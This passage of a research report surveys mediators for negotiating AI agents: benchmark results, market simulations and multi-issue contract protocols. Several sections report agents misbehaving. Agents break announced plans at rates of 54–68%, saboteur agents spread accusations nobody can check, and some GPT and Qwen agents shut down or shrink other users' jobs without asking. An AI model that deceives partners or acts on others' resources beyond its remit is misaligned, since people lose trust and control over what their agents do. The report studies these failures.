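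Trades on a digital platform are easy to hand over to a mediator in this way. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a barter market with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. An agent could accept a trade, take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. If both sides delegated, the mediator carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Over 200 rounds, during which the researchers added up to 16 programmed cheats, honest agents earned an average total of 1,556 with the mediator and 1,209 with communication alone. The mediator did best of the eight arrangements tested. With binding contracts that penalized breach, honest agents averaged only 1,130, partly because agents often rejected the contracts or let them expire. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact ranking might change if the simulation were repeated.

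Other actions are harder to hand over. Tennenholtz points out that members of parliament can't give a mediator their right to vote, though they could promise to follow its choice. A state is likewise unlikely to let a mediator command its army, though a company's purchasing agent can let one place an order. If the parties can only promise to follow the mediator, they need a way to make the promise binding.

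The mediator also has to see who has delegated. That is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the Pareto Mediator generally also needs to know what the players who haven't delegated are doing. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe a mediator on a network router that sees every player's move before it acts. They look for rules that no group would want to leave, whatever everyone else did, and find that the Prisoner's Dilemma is practically the only game where a mediator can achieve this knowing only who delegated. *Routing Mediators* shows that some well-informed mediators can secure outcomes that are fair, efficient and stable against deviations by groups. Rival AI agents might reasonably refuse to send all their moves through a system that sees this much.

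Finally, the mediator's rule must stay fixed after the parties have chosen whether to delegate. In Chicken, a mediator acting for only one party does better to swerve once it knows that the other will dare. If parties expect the mediator to give in, they will choose not to delegate and will dare, just as weak parties will lie to a mediator that never quits. Fixed code can prevent this if the parties can check which code will run. Agents that can read each other's programs could build the same conditional rule into themselves and do without the mediator.

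## What language-model agents do when offered a mediator

A mediator that acts for the parties can make cooperation each party's best choice, but the parties still have to recognise this and delegate. Tewolde and colleagues ran the first test of whether language models do so in their CoopEval benchmark. Most of the models used the mediator well, but the weakest gained little from it.

### Six models in four dilemmas

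The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four games where everyone does better if all cooperate but individuals gain by defecting.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers receive that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other. In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with a second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Every possible line-up of models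 played each game three times, and the whole benchmark included more than 50,000 decisions.

The agents designed the mediator themselves. Each proposed a rule for which action the mediator would take if one agent delegated, if two did and, in the public goods game, if three did. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw settled ties. Each agent then saw the winning rule and chose whether to delegate or act for itself.

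The researchers compared mediation with three other arrangements. Under repetition, the same players met for many rounds and could see the last three. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and saw those partners' records. Under contracts, players could sign an agreement that attached a payment to each action, such as a fine for defecting, paid to the other players. Agents proposed and voted on contracts just as they did with mediators, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed.

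In theory, all of these can produce full cooperation. As the previous section explained, a mediator can support any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium. The same is true of contracts and, if another round is likely enough, of repetition and the fullest form of reputation. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for subgame perfect equilibrium, where each player's plan is a best reply from every point in the game onward, so nobody relies on an empty threat.

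The proof for mediation extends the previous section's argument to the proposals and the vote. Each player proposes the mediator described there, approves only that mediator, and plays its part of the Nash equilibrium if another mediator wins. No player gains by deviating. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of these arrangements.

### Who cooperated

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which better-performing models become more common.

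| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

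Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. Agents that can announce their plans don't reliably do better, because they often don't follow them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents publicly announced an action before choosing what to do, and average lying rates ranged from 54% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

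Models also differ in whether they treat an announcement as binding. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), these differences led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of broken announcements were ones the agent had already privately planned to break. Delegation avoids this problem because an agent can't go back on a move it has handed over.

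Contracts beat mediation overall almost entirely because of the public goods game. As in the common-fund game earlier, if the mediator contributes for only two delegators, the third player has an incentive to stay out. A stable rule must therefore contribute only if all three delegate, so a single holdout leaves everyone with a payoff of 1. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a holdout. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B were the least reliable delegators, and at least one of them appeared in 56% of the possible pairs and 70% of the possible trios. A contract also needs everyone's signature, but agents signed winning contracts more readily than those two models delegated.

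Contracts move payoffs from one player to another, a drawback that doesn't show in the averages. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if every player had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These figures varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. Contracts also require players to have something to pay each other with.

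### Good rules and unreliable delegators

The models were fairly good at designing mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the rules they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, while Qwen3-30B's often failed in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

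A typical design flaw is a mediator that cooperates too readily on behalf of a lone delegator. One mediator among the paper's sample prompts takes the same action whether one player delegates or both do. If that action is to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player does better by not delegating and defecting, which earns 3. The traveller's dilemma leaves more room for error, because a mediator that names 5 for two delegators is stable as long as it names a different number for a player who delegates alone.

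The vote filtered out many bad designs. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time, although mediators in the public goods game did worse. A group therefore needs only one member that can write a good rule, if the others can recognise it.

Delegating was harder for some models than voting. With a mediator, both versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen3-30B scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.243. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

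Such mistakes are harmful because other players can benefit from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.08 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator, more than the 2 available from mutual cooperation, which it can only have done by sometimes scoring 3 against an opponent that cooperated without protection. GPT-4o averaged 1.31. A mediator therefore protects agents that use it, but not a principal whose agent doesn't understand the offer.

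This also explains the perfect score under selection. The simulation began with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperates, and the average falls to 0.021. With a mediator, the share of models that fail to delegate shrinks, and the remaining models cooperate fully. The simulation used results from the six existing models without retraining them, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained agents to exploit a mediator.

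Tewolde and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons agents gave. Self-interest and equilibrium reasoning were the most common, so the cooperation did not depend on goodwill. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that mediators and contracts did well because agents can easily see what they change. Reputation requires an agent to interpret a partner's history and guess from it how the partner will act. When agents could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners, the score for reputation fell from 0.321 to 0.227.

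Tewolde cautions that the scores apply to particular implementations and that the vote may explain part of the success of mediators and contracts. Without a vote, agents choosing among several similar mediators might delegate to different ones. The benchmark used small, stylised games, and its six models all date from 2025 or earlier. Its newer models delegated more reliably than GPT-4o, so current models may well score higher, at least in games this simple.

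### A market with saboteurs

Mediation also did best in Ng and Shen's barter market, where agents used a mediator repeatedly instead of once. At the start, they voted on what the mediator would do if both sides of a trade delegated to it and if only one did. The options were to carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference or cancel. Agents then decided for each trade whether to use the mediator.

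When offered a mediator, the language-model agents delegated 57.8% of their trades to it. As Ng and Shen raised the number of programmed cheats from 0 to 16, honest agents' average earnings per 50 rounds rose from 359 to 407 with the mediator, but fell from 318 to 283 with communication alone. Honest agents also completed their direct trades with each other without any cheating. Ng and Shen think having the option of mediation deterred cheating, but agents may have skipped the mediator when they already trusted their partner.

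The researchers then replaced the programmed cheats with saboteurs running on the same language model as the honest agents, and tried six versions of their instructions. The most damaging version told saboteurs to cite real trades from the public record and add accusations nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. The saboteurs also proposed attractive trades and then failed to deliver. Honest agents' total earnings fell by 13.3%, to 1,350, still more than they earned with communication alone against the simpler cheats.

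The mediator could guarantee a trade once two agents had agreed to it, but it couldn't help them decide whom to trust. In the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, compared with 1,912 when they faced programmed cheats.

The size of the damage is uncertain. The first version of the saboteurs' instructions appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those saboteurs unintentionally gave the market more trading partners, but each version was run only once, so chance might explain a gain or loss of this size.

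### When the mediator is itself a language model

These experiments show that capable models can recognise and use a good rule, but they provide very little evidence about how well a language model would mediate an open-ended dispute. In CoopEval, the agents knew every payoff, chose from two to four actions, and could check the mediator's whole rule in a few lines. In the barter market, the mediator was also ordinary code with a fixed rule. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might propose in a contract dispute, so an agent can't work out whether delegating to it is safe.

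Erdogan and colleagues came closer to testing this in the small trial mentioned earlier. Two agents traded goods that they valued differently, and a third copy of the same model could propose a trade. In one market, agent A had three units of X and one of Y, while agent B had one of X and three of Y. Each unit of X was worth 5 to A and 55 to B, and each unit of Y was worth 95 to A and 45 to B.

Swapping all three X for all three Y gives A a gain of 270 and B a gain of 30, for a total of 300. But B would prefer to give only one Y for the three X, which would raise B's gain to 120 but reduce A's to 80 and the total to 200. Agents that know the exact values can find such trades and push for them. Across all the two-good markets, GPT-6 Sol agents captured 97.7% of the possible gains in direct talks when they knew only how the other side ranked the goods, and 90.8% when they knew the exact values.

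The researchers instructed the mediator to maximise the total gain. It made one proposal, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. They tested four models on 30 markets in which B, as in this example, had more to gain from a lopsided trade. When the mediator knew the exact values, the total gain was close to the maximum. When it knew only the rankings or less, the agents did better by talking directly, because they could learn about each other as they talked, while the mediator had to propose a trade immediately.

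This result is encouraging for mediators that hold both sides' secrets, but the trial left out the hardest part of the job, which is getting agents to report their values truthfully. The researchers gave the mediator the true values directly. B also couldn't make a counteroffer, and an agent that expected another round might well turn down a gain of 30 in the hope of getting 120. The mediated trades differed from the direct talks in the instructions, the goal and the number of messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping information private.

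Two other projects simulate mediation with language models on all sides. *ProMediate* (2025) is a test bed in which a model such as GPT-4.1 mediates negotiations among several simulated people. Its measures include how far the group moves towards consensus and how quickly the mediator responds. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses model agents to reproduce civil disputes. Both are mainly useful for studying human mediation, because an agent playing a stubborn neighbour doesn't necessarily behave like one trying to get the best price for a real principal.

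A trial with human parties gives a better idea of what a language model can do when it has to ask for the information. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. People in the mediated pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had no mediator.

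The model rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the parties had overlooked. Yang and Nyarko argue that people can be candid at this stage because their deal is already safe. A buyer with an urgent deadline would hide it while negotiating the price, but can reveal it once the seller can no longer use it to charge more.

AI agents could follow the same procedure, but they might be less candid. The researchers told participants that they weren't competing with each other for their bonuses, which removed much of the reason to withhold information. An agent working for a profit-seeking principal might keep some information secret to get a larger share of the value the mediator adds.

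### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents for different users can also interfere with each other when they aren't bargaining. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. They used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends placing a group order or booking.

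The coordinator did better than a team of agents in every setting. In the group bookings, it met a particular user's request about twice as often. The table shows how two models did in the other three settings, as a percentage of the best possible result. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
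|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Merging code** | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Clinic** | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Many of the failures had little to do with conflicting interests. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but only 47% to 67% of the time did it have the message in view when it placed the order.

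The coordinator replaces the users' agents instead of helping them agree, so it isn't a mediator. Paliskara and colleagues also tested something much closer to a mediator by adding a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams that shared a computing budget. In one version only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in another it could only give advice. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every size, and even the lead that could only advise made a large difference. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, both versions also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

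Simpler fixes sometimes work better than appointing a lead. When the researchers reran failed group bookings with Opus 5, letting only a lead place the order met the user's request 47.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% for simply trying again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%. In the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent brought Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, well above the result with a coordinator. Before adding a mediator, a platform should check whether its agents are failing for a simpler reason.

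A signal can sometimes help agents coordinate even if it contains no advice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number completed from 6.00 to 7.25 for the model Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving every agent in a group the same number didn't produce this gain, and Sol's groups did worse. As with Aumann's mediator, the benefit came from agents receiving different private signals. It also depended on the model, since agents running on Haiku made the same choice whatever number they saw.

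Leads and signals may be less effective when principals' interests clash more sharply. Users in *Worse Together* described their needs honestly, and the researchers measured success mainly for the group. A lead that ranks jobs by value has to leave some user's job undone. If that user's agent serves only its own principal, it has a reason to exaggerate how urgent the job is or to ignore the lead.

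## Mediators in negotiations over many issues

Most of the negotiations discussed so far have concerned a single price or a choice among a few moves. A commercial contract can have a hundred clauses, and finding a good combination is difficult even if both sides are honest. Klein, Faratin and colleagues point out in *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003) that 50 clauses, each either included or left out, allow about 10¹⁵ contracts. A program that checked a million contracts per second would take over 35 years to check them all.

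The value of one clause often depends on others, just as the value of a couch depends on whether it matches the chair. When it does, a party can't say what a clause is worth without knowing the rest of the contract. If each clause had a fixed value, the number of clauses would not matter much, because each party could value the 50 clauses one at a time and the mediator could add up the answers.

This also undermines ordinary haggling, in which each side starts from its ideal contract and concedes as little as possible at each step. In simulations for the same team's *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), haggling led to an optimal contract when the clauses were independent. When they weren't, the parties' combined payoff averaged 94% of the maximum. The smallest concession may then be a contract very different from the current offer, and an agent can't find it without searching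 the whole space of possible contracts.

### Editing a single draft

Human mediators often handle complex talks by working on one shared draft, known as a single text. In the version that Klein and colleagues simulated, the mediator starts with a random draft, and each party votes to accept or reject it. The mediator then changes one clause at random in the last draft that both accepted and asks them to vote again, repeating this for a fixed number of proposals. Each party has to reveal only whether the new draft is better for it than the last accepted one, not what a contract is worth to it.

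The method can get stuck with just two clauses. Suppose a supplier could reserve factory capacity for a buyer, and the buyer could commit to a minimum order. Either clause alone leaves the side making the promise worse off by 1 and the other side better off by 1. Together, the clauses let the supplier plan production, and both sides gain.

| Contract | Supplier's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
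| **00: neither clause** | 4 | 4 |
| **10: reserved capacity only** | 3 | 5 |
| **01: minimum order only** | 5 | 3 |
| **11: both clauses** | 7 | 7 |

If the talks start at 00, the supplier rejects 10 and the buyer rejects 01. The mediator has no other single change to offer, so the parties stay at 4 each and never see the contract that would give them 7 each. The mediator could try changing two clauses at once, but a contract with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs of clauses and 161,700 sets of three, and nobody knows in advance how many changes an improvement requires.

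Simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal, avoids the trap by accepting temporary losses. A party using it accepts every improvement, and accepts a loss of ΔU with probability e^(−ΔU/T). The "temperature" T starts high and gradually falls, so the party accepts fewer losses over time.

If T is 2, the supplier accepts the move from 00 to 10, a loss of 1, with probability e^(−1/2), or 61%. When the mediator then adds the minimum order, both sides gain and accept. They are much less likely to drop it again, because the supplier would lose 4 and the buyer 2, and both would have to agree. The probability of that is e^(−2) × e^(−1), or about 5%. When T has fallen to 0.5, the supplier still accepts the move from 00 to 10 13.5% of the time, but both parties accept the move from 11 back to 10 only about six times in a million. The draft is therefore very likely to end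 up at 11.

### The advantage of being stubborn

Klein and colleagues tested this with two simulated agents and 100 clauses. For every pair of clauses, each agent had a random value between −1 and +1, which counted toward its payoff if the contract contained both. Some agents annealed, while stubborn agents accepted only improvements. The table shows each agent's final payoff as a percentage of its payoff from its own ideal contract, with A's result first.

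| | B is stubborn | B anneals |
|---|---|---|
| **A is stubborn** | 73%, 74% | 99%, 51% |
| **A anneals** | 51%, 99% | 84%, 84% |

Two annealing agents reached 98% of the highest possible combined payoff, compared with 86% for two stubborn ones. But an agent does better by being stubborn whatever the other does, which makes the choice a Prisoner's Dilemma. An annealing agent accepts almost anything at first, so a stubborn opponent can pull the draft towards its own ideal.

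Klein and colleagues tried two ways for the agents to protect themselves. In the first, an agent begins by annealing and becomes stubborn if the other side is. Stubborn agents reject more drafts, but the difference becomes clear only after several hundred proposals, and the first 100 already settle 40% to 60% of the final combined payoff. In the second, an agent starts at a low temperature. This removes its disadvantage, but the combined payoff is then only slightly better than with two stubborn agents.

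The better solution was to move the annealing into the mediator. The agents can stay stubborn, while the mediator sometimes continues from a draft that one or both of them rejected, and does so less often as the talks go on. Each agent also marks its vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counts as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator continues from any draft whose total is at least zero, so one agent's strong accept can override the other's weak reject. It only occasionally continues from a draft with a negative total.

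In the two-clause example, the buyer might weakly accept 10 and the supplier weakly reject it, for a total of −1. If the mediator continues from 10 anyway, both sides will vote for 11 when it comes up, without either having had to vote for a loss. In simulations with 100 clauses, this mediator achieved about 99% of the highest combined payoff when agents voted honestly. It did significantly worse without the strong and weak marks.

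Agents can cheat by marking every vote as strong. To counter this, Klein and colleagues limited overrides, in which the mediator adopts a draft that one agent supports and the other rejects. Neither agent could be more than three overrides ahead of the other at any point in the talks.

| | Mediator without the limit | Mediator with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both honest** | 84% each | 84% each |
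| **One exaggerates** | exaggerator 93%, honest agent 66% | exaggerator 78%, honest agent 81% |
| **Both exaggerate** | 81% each | 79% each |

With the limit, an agent does better by being honest, whether or not the other agent exaggerates, because overrides are scarce and an exaggerator wastes them on drafts it only slightly prefers. Two simpler rules failed. If the mediator limits the number of strong votes, an exaggerator can save them for the end. If it only balances the total number of overrides, exaggerators still win too many during the negotiation.

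The evidence for this fix comes from simulations. In them, agents did not benefit from exaggerating all the time, at random or only near the end, but Klein and colleagues had no proof that honesty is always best. An AI agent trained against this mediator might find a way of lying that benefits it. Because the mediator can override votes during the talks, each principal should keep the right to reject the final contract.

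### Bidding with sets of contracts

Each experimental run with the annealing mediator took 2,500 proposals. In the protocol from Ito, Hattori and Klein's *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, the agents instead do most of the searching themselves. The paper gives the example of engineers designing a car, who can't just add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine. Each agent searches its own preferences for regions of good contracts and submits these as bids, each with a value attached. The mediator looks for combinations of bids, one from each agent, that have at least one contract in common, and picks the combination with the highest total value.

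Suppose a supplier and a buyer are negotiating a delivery time and a warranty. The supplier can offer a longer warranty if it has more time to test the goods.

| | Delivery | Warranty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's bid 1** | 2–5 weeks | 0–4 years | 60 |
| **Supplier's bid 2** | 7–9 weeks | 3–6 years | 80 |
| **Buyer's bid 1** | 4–6 weeks | 2–5 years | 75 |
| **Buyer's bid 2** | 8–9 weeks | 5–9 years | 50 |

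The two bids numbered 1 overlap at four to five weeks and two to four years, for a total of 135. The two bids numbered 2 overlap at eight to nine weeks and five to six years, for a total of 130. No other pair overlaps, so the mediator picks a contract from the first overlap, which has the higher total. The supplier would prefer the second, and could get it by raising its bid there from 80 to 90. Like the mediators discussed earlier, this protocol needs some way to encourage truthful reports.

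Bidding easily solves the problem of the reserved capacity and the minimum order, because each party's best contract contains both clauses and both would bid for it. Bidding gets harder with more agents, because the number of combinations to check is the number of bids per agent raised to the power of the number of agents. *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2008) describes a limit of 6.4 million combinations, which allows two agents about 2,500 bids each, five agents about 23 each, and ten agents only four each. With so few bids, the agents often miss an overlap that exists. With five agents and seven issues, the protocol failed about 40% of the time.

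In Fujita and colleagues' solution, two agents search for contracts on behalf of the group. The mediator picks the two that are willing to reveal the most about their preferences. These two find contracts that suit them both, and the other agents only accept or reject them. If the talks fail, the agents lower their standards and try again, and those that have revealed the least must lower theirs the most.

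In tests with five issues, this protocol always produced an agreement. With four issues and up to 100 agents, it achieved more than 80% of the highest possible total payoff. But the researchers had set up this last test so that some contracts were acceptable to everyone, which may not be true of real groups of 100.

### Dividing a contract into parts

A mediator can search far more efficiently if it knows which clauses affect each other. Suppose a contract has 21 clauses, each with two options, and one clause affects two groups of ten that don't otherwise affect each other. For each option of that one clause, the mediator can find the best version of each group separately. This takes 2 × (2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰) = 4,096 evaluations instead of 2²¹, or about 2.1 million.

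*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) applies this to much larger contracts. Its mediator represents a contract as a network, with a point for each clause and a line between any two clauses that depend on each other. It uses standard software to find a small set of clauses whose removal would break the network into separate parts. For every combination of those clauses, it asks the agents about contracts within each part and compares the results.

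The mediator needed far fewer questions when a few clauses had most of the connections in the network. With 50 clauses and 50 dependences, it needed about 61,000 questions on average in such networks and about 807,000 when the connections were random. A contract with a few central terms, such as quantity and delivery date, should be closer to the first case. Robu and Klein expect most real preferences to have this structure, but they tested only computer-generated networks. They completed negotiations with up to 200 clauses and estimated the effort for 2,000.

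This approach and the annealing mediator suit different contracts. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, every clause could affect every other, so the contract could not have been divided. Annealing can handle such contracts, but it finds a good contract rather than the best one. Division finds the best one if the agents answer truthfully and the network breaks up easily. Software can answer 61,000 questions, but this could become expensive if a language model has to read a full contract for each one.

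Agents may also be unwilling or unable to put a number on each contract. They can instead tell the mediator which of two contracts they prefer, but this took 4 to 5.5 times as many questions in Robu and Klein's tests. Comparisons also can't reveal which contract has the highest total value, though they can reveal which contracts are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other contract would make one party better off without making another worse off.

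### Choosing between efficient contracts

Many contracts may be efficient, some better for one party and some for the other, so a mediator that drafts a settlement needs a rule for choosing among them. The two best-known rules start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail.

The Nash bargaining solution is the contract that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used it as a benchmark for their buyers and sellers. In the failed sale at the start of this report, the solution is a price of 24.5, because (p − 22.4) × (26.6 − p) is largest when p is halfway between the two limits.

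The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient contract that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. That largest gain comes from the party's favourite contract among those that leave nobody worse off than disagreement would. For a simple sale, the solution is also the midpoint.

The two rules differ when one party has more to gain. Suppose two firms, A and B, can split 10 points of gain however they like, but B can't use more than 6. The Nash solution is still 5 each, because 5 × 5 is the largest product and B's limit doesn't rule it out. A's largest possible gain is 10 and B's is 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.25 and B 3.75, which is 62.5% of each firm's maximum.

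Each rule follows from a short list of principles. Both rules pick efficient contracts, treat the parties symmetrically and don't depend on the units or zero point of a party's scale. The Nash solution also stays the same if someone removes contracts other than the one it picks. Kalai–Smorodinsky replaces this last principle with a guarantee that new options can't hurt either party unless they change someone's largest possible gain. No principle settles which rule is right, and A and B would prefer different rules here, which can itself cause conflict.

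### When the mediator knows only directions

Both rules require the mediator to know how much each party gains from a contract. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) studies what a mediator can do if it learns only each party's preferred direction, the small change to the current terms that the party would like most. A mediator can estimate this by asking the party which of two drafts it prefers. Parties may find such questions easier to answer than "what is this contract worth to you?", and may be more willing to answer them.

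Gupta and colleagues prove that no procedure with only this information can find the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every standard bargaining problem. In their example, the parties negotiate a single term, x, between 0 and 1. A wants x to be 0 and has a loss of x², while B wants it to be 1 and has a loss of (x − 1)². If they don't agree, each has a loss of 1. Both solutions are at x = 0.5.

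If A's cost changes to x⁴, A still wants x to be as low as possible, so its preferred direction is the same at every point. But A loses less from a compromise, so the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. A mediator that sees only directions can't distinguish the two cases, so it must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

The same example shows how a party could manipulate a mediator that asks for numbers. If A's true cost is x² but it reports x, the Nash solution moves to about 0.42 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.38, both in A's favour.

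Simply adding the two directions together doesn't work either. Wherever the draft starts, A pulls one way, B pulls equally hard the other way, and nothing moves. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose the Direction-based Bargaining Solution, or DiBS, which gives more weight to a party that is further from its ideal contract. At each step, the mediator updates the terms as follows:

new x = x + α × Σᵢ (distance from x to i's ideal) × (i's preferred direction),

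where α is the size of the step. If the draft starts at 0.8, A pulls down with a force of 0.8 and B pulls up with a force of 0.2. With α = 0.25, the draft moves to 0.65, then 0.575, and gradually approaches 0.5. It follows exactly the same path if A's cost is x⁴.

DiBS therefore prevents a party from gaining by exaggerating how strongly it feels, but a party can still gain by lying about what it wants. If A's ideal were really 0.2, an honest report would lead to x = 0.6, while claiming an ideal of 0 would lead to 0.5, which A prefers. The result can also depend on the units of the terms, because the mediator measures distance across quantities as different as dollars and days. The parties would have to agree on units first.

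Gupta and colleagues' guarantee that the process settles on an efficient contract holds only if each party's costs rise smoothly and ever more steeply away from a single ideal. Contracts whose clauses affect each other often break this assumption because they have many separate good versions. The process did settle without it in one test, where ten simulated agents chose positions on a plane. DiBS gave a balanced result even after the researchers distorted half of the agents' costs, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted strongly towards those agents.

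In another test, ten investors shared a portfolio of up to 50 stocks, and the mediator estimated their preferred directions from simple comparisons. It could make up to 10,000 comparisons per investor at each step, and its estimates improved as it made more. Even with very few, the typical result was closer to the right portfolio than the starting point was, though this is a weak standard.

### Adding knowledge and resources

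A mediator can also make new contracts possible. *Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two agents with one nail between them. Agent A wants to hang a picture and has a hammer and a screw. Agent B wants to hang a mirror and has the nail. As far as they know, both jobs need a hammer and a nail, so only one of them can succeed. The mediator owns a screwdriver and knows that a screw can hold a mirror. B can therefore hang the mirror with A's screw and the mediator's screwdriver, and give A the nail.

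Trescak and colleagues' mediator works in rounds. Each agent first gives it facts or offers resources, which the other agent doesn't see. The mediator adds these to the information it already has, resolves any contradictions, and tries to construct a solution. If both agents accept the solution, the dispute ends. If only one rejects it, the agents negotiate changes. If both reject it, or they can't agree on changes, the mediator records their reasons and starts another round. It stops when it has no solution and the agents have nothing new to add.

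This approach is called argumentation-based because proposals come with reasons that the agents can challenge. When B rejects a plan and gives a reason, such as "I have no hammer", the mediator learns what to look for, rather than only that B dislikes the plan.

The example depends on very cooperative agents, which believe everything the mediator tells them and give away anything they don't need when asked. The mediator is equally generous with its own resources. If A and B were rival firms, A might demand a high price for its screw once it learned that B needed it, and either agent might doubt the mediator's advice. Still, the example shows the value of outside knowledge, which Fey and Ramsay's theorem leaves out.

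Language models have much of this knowledge, and Yang and Nyarko's trial with human negotiators suggests that they can use it. Only 12 of the 75 mediated pairs had included anything besides the price in their original agreement. The model added other terms in all 75 cases, usually specifying when and how the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer of the web domain, and who would cover the fees.

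Older software was much less successful at improving finished deals. In a study by Gettinger and colleagues, cited by Yang and Nyarko, 163 pairs had reached agreements that left room for improvement, but only 52 entered the follow-up stage and 21 improved their deal. Yang and Nyarko think such systems worked poorly because they relied on preferences people had stated before the talks and required the parties to reopen negotiations to use a suggestion. Their language model avoided both problems.

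But they measured satisfaction rather than actual gains, so it isn't clear how much the extra terms were worth. People without a mediator also weren't interviewed after their deal, so some of the difference in satisfaction may come from the attention the others received.

### Language models between software agents

Research on language-model agents has only recently moved from negotiating single prices to negotiating contracts with several terms. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate over five issues with four options each, which allows 1,024 deals. One party proposes a complete deal in each round, and the first proposal to pass is final. Each agent has a separate score for every option, so the value of one choice doesn't depend on the others. A mediator that knew all the scores could find the deal with the highest total by adding up the agents' scores for each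 of the 20 options and picking the highest-scoring option on each issue. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) covers markets with several buyers, sellers and products, and judges deals by the benefit they create as well as by price.

Neither work tests the kind of mediator described here. *ProMediate* comes closer, since its mediator is instructed to track how much of a contract the group agrees on and to suggest options, but the parties are simulated people. The closest test between software agents is still the small trial by Erdogan and colleagues, which involved only two goods. No published test seems to have had a language model mediate a contract with many interdependent clauses between agents for rival principals.

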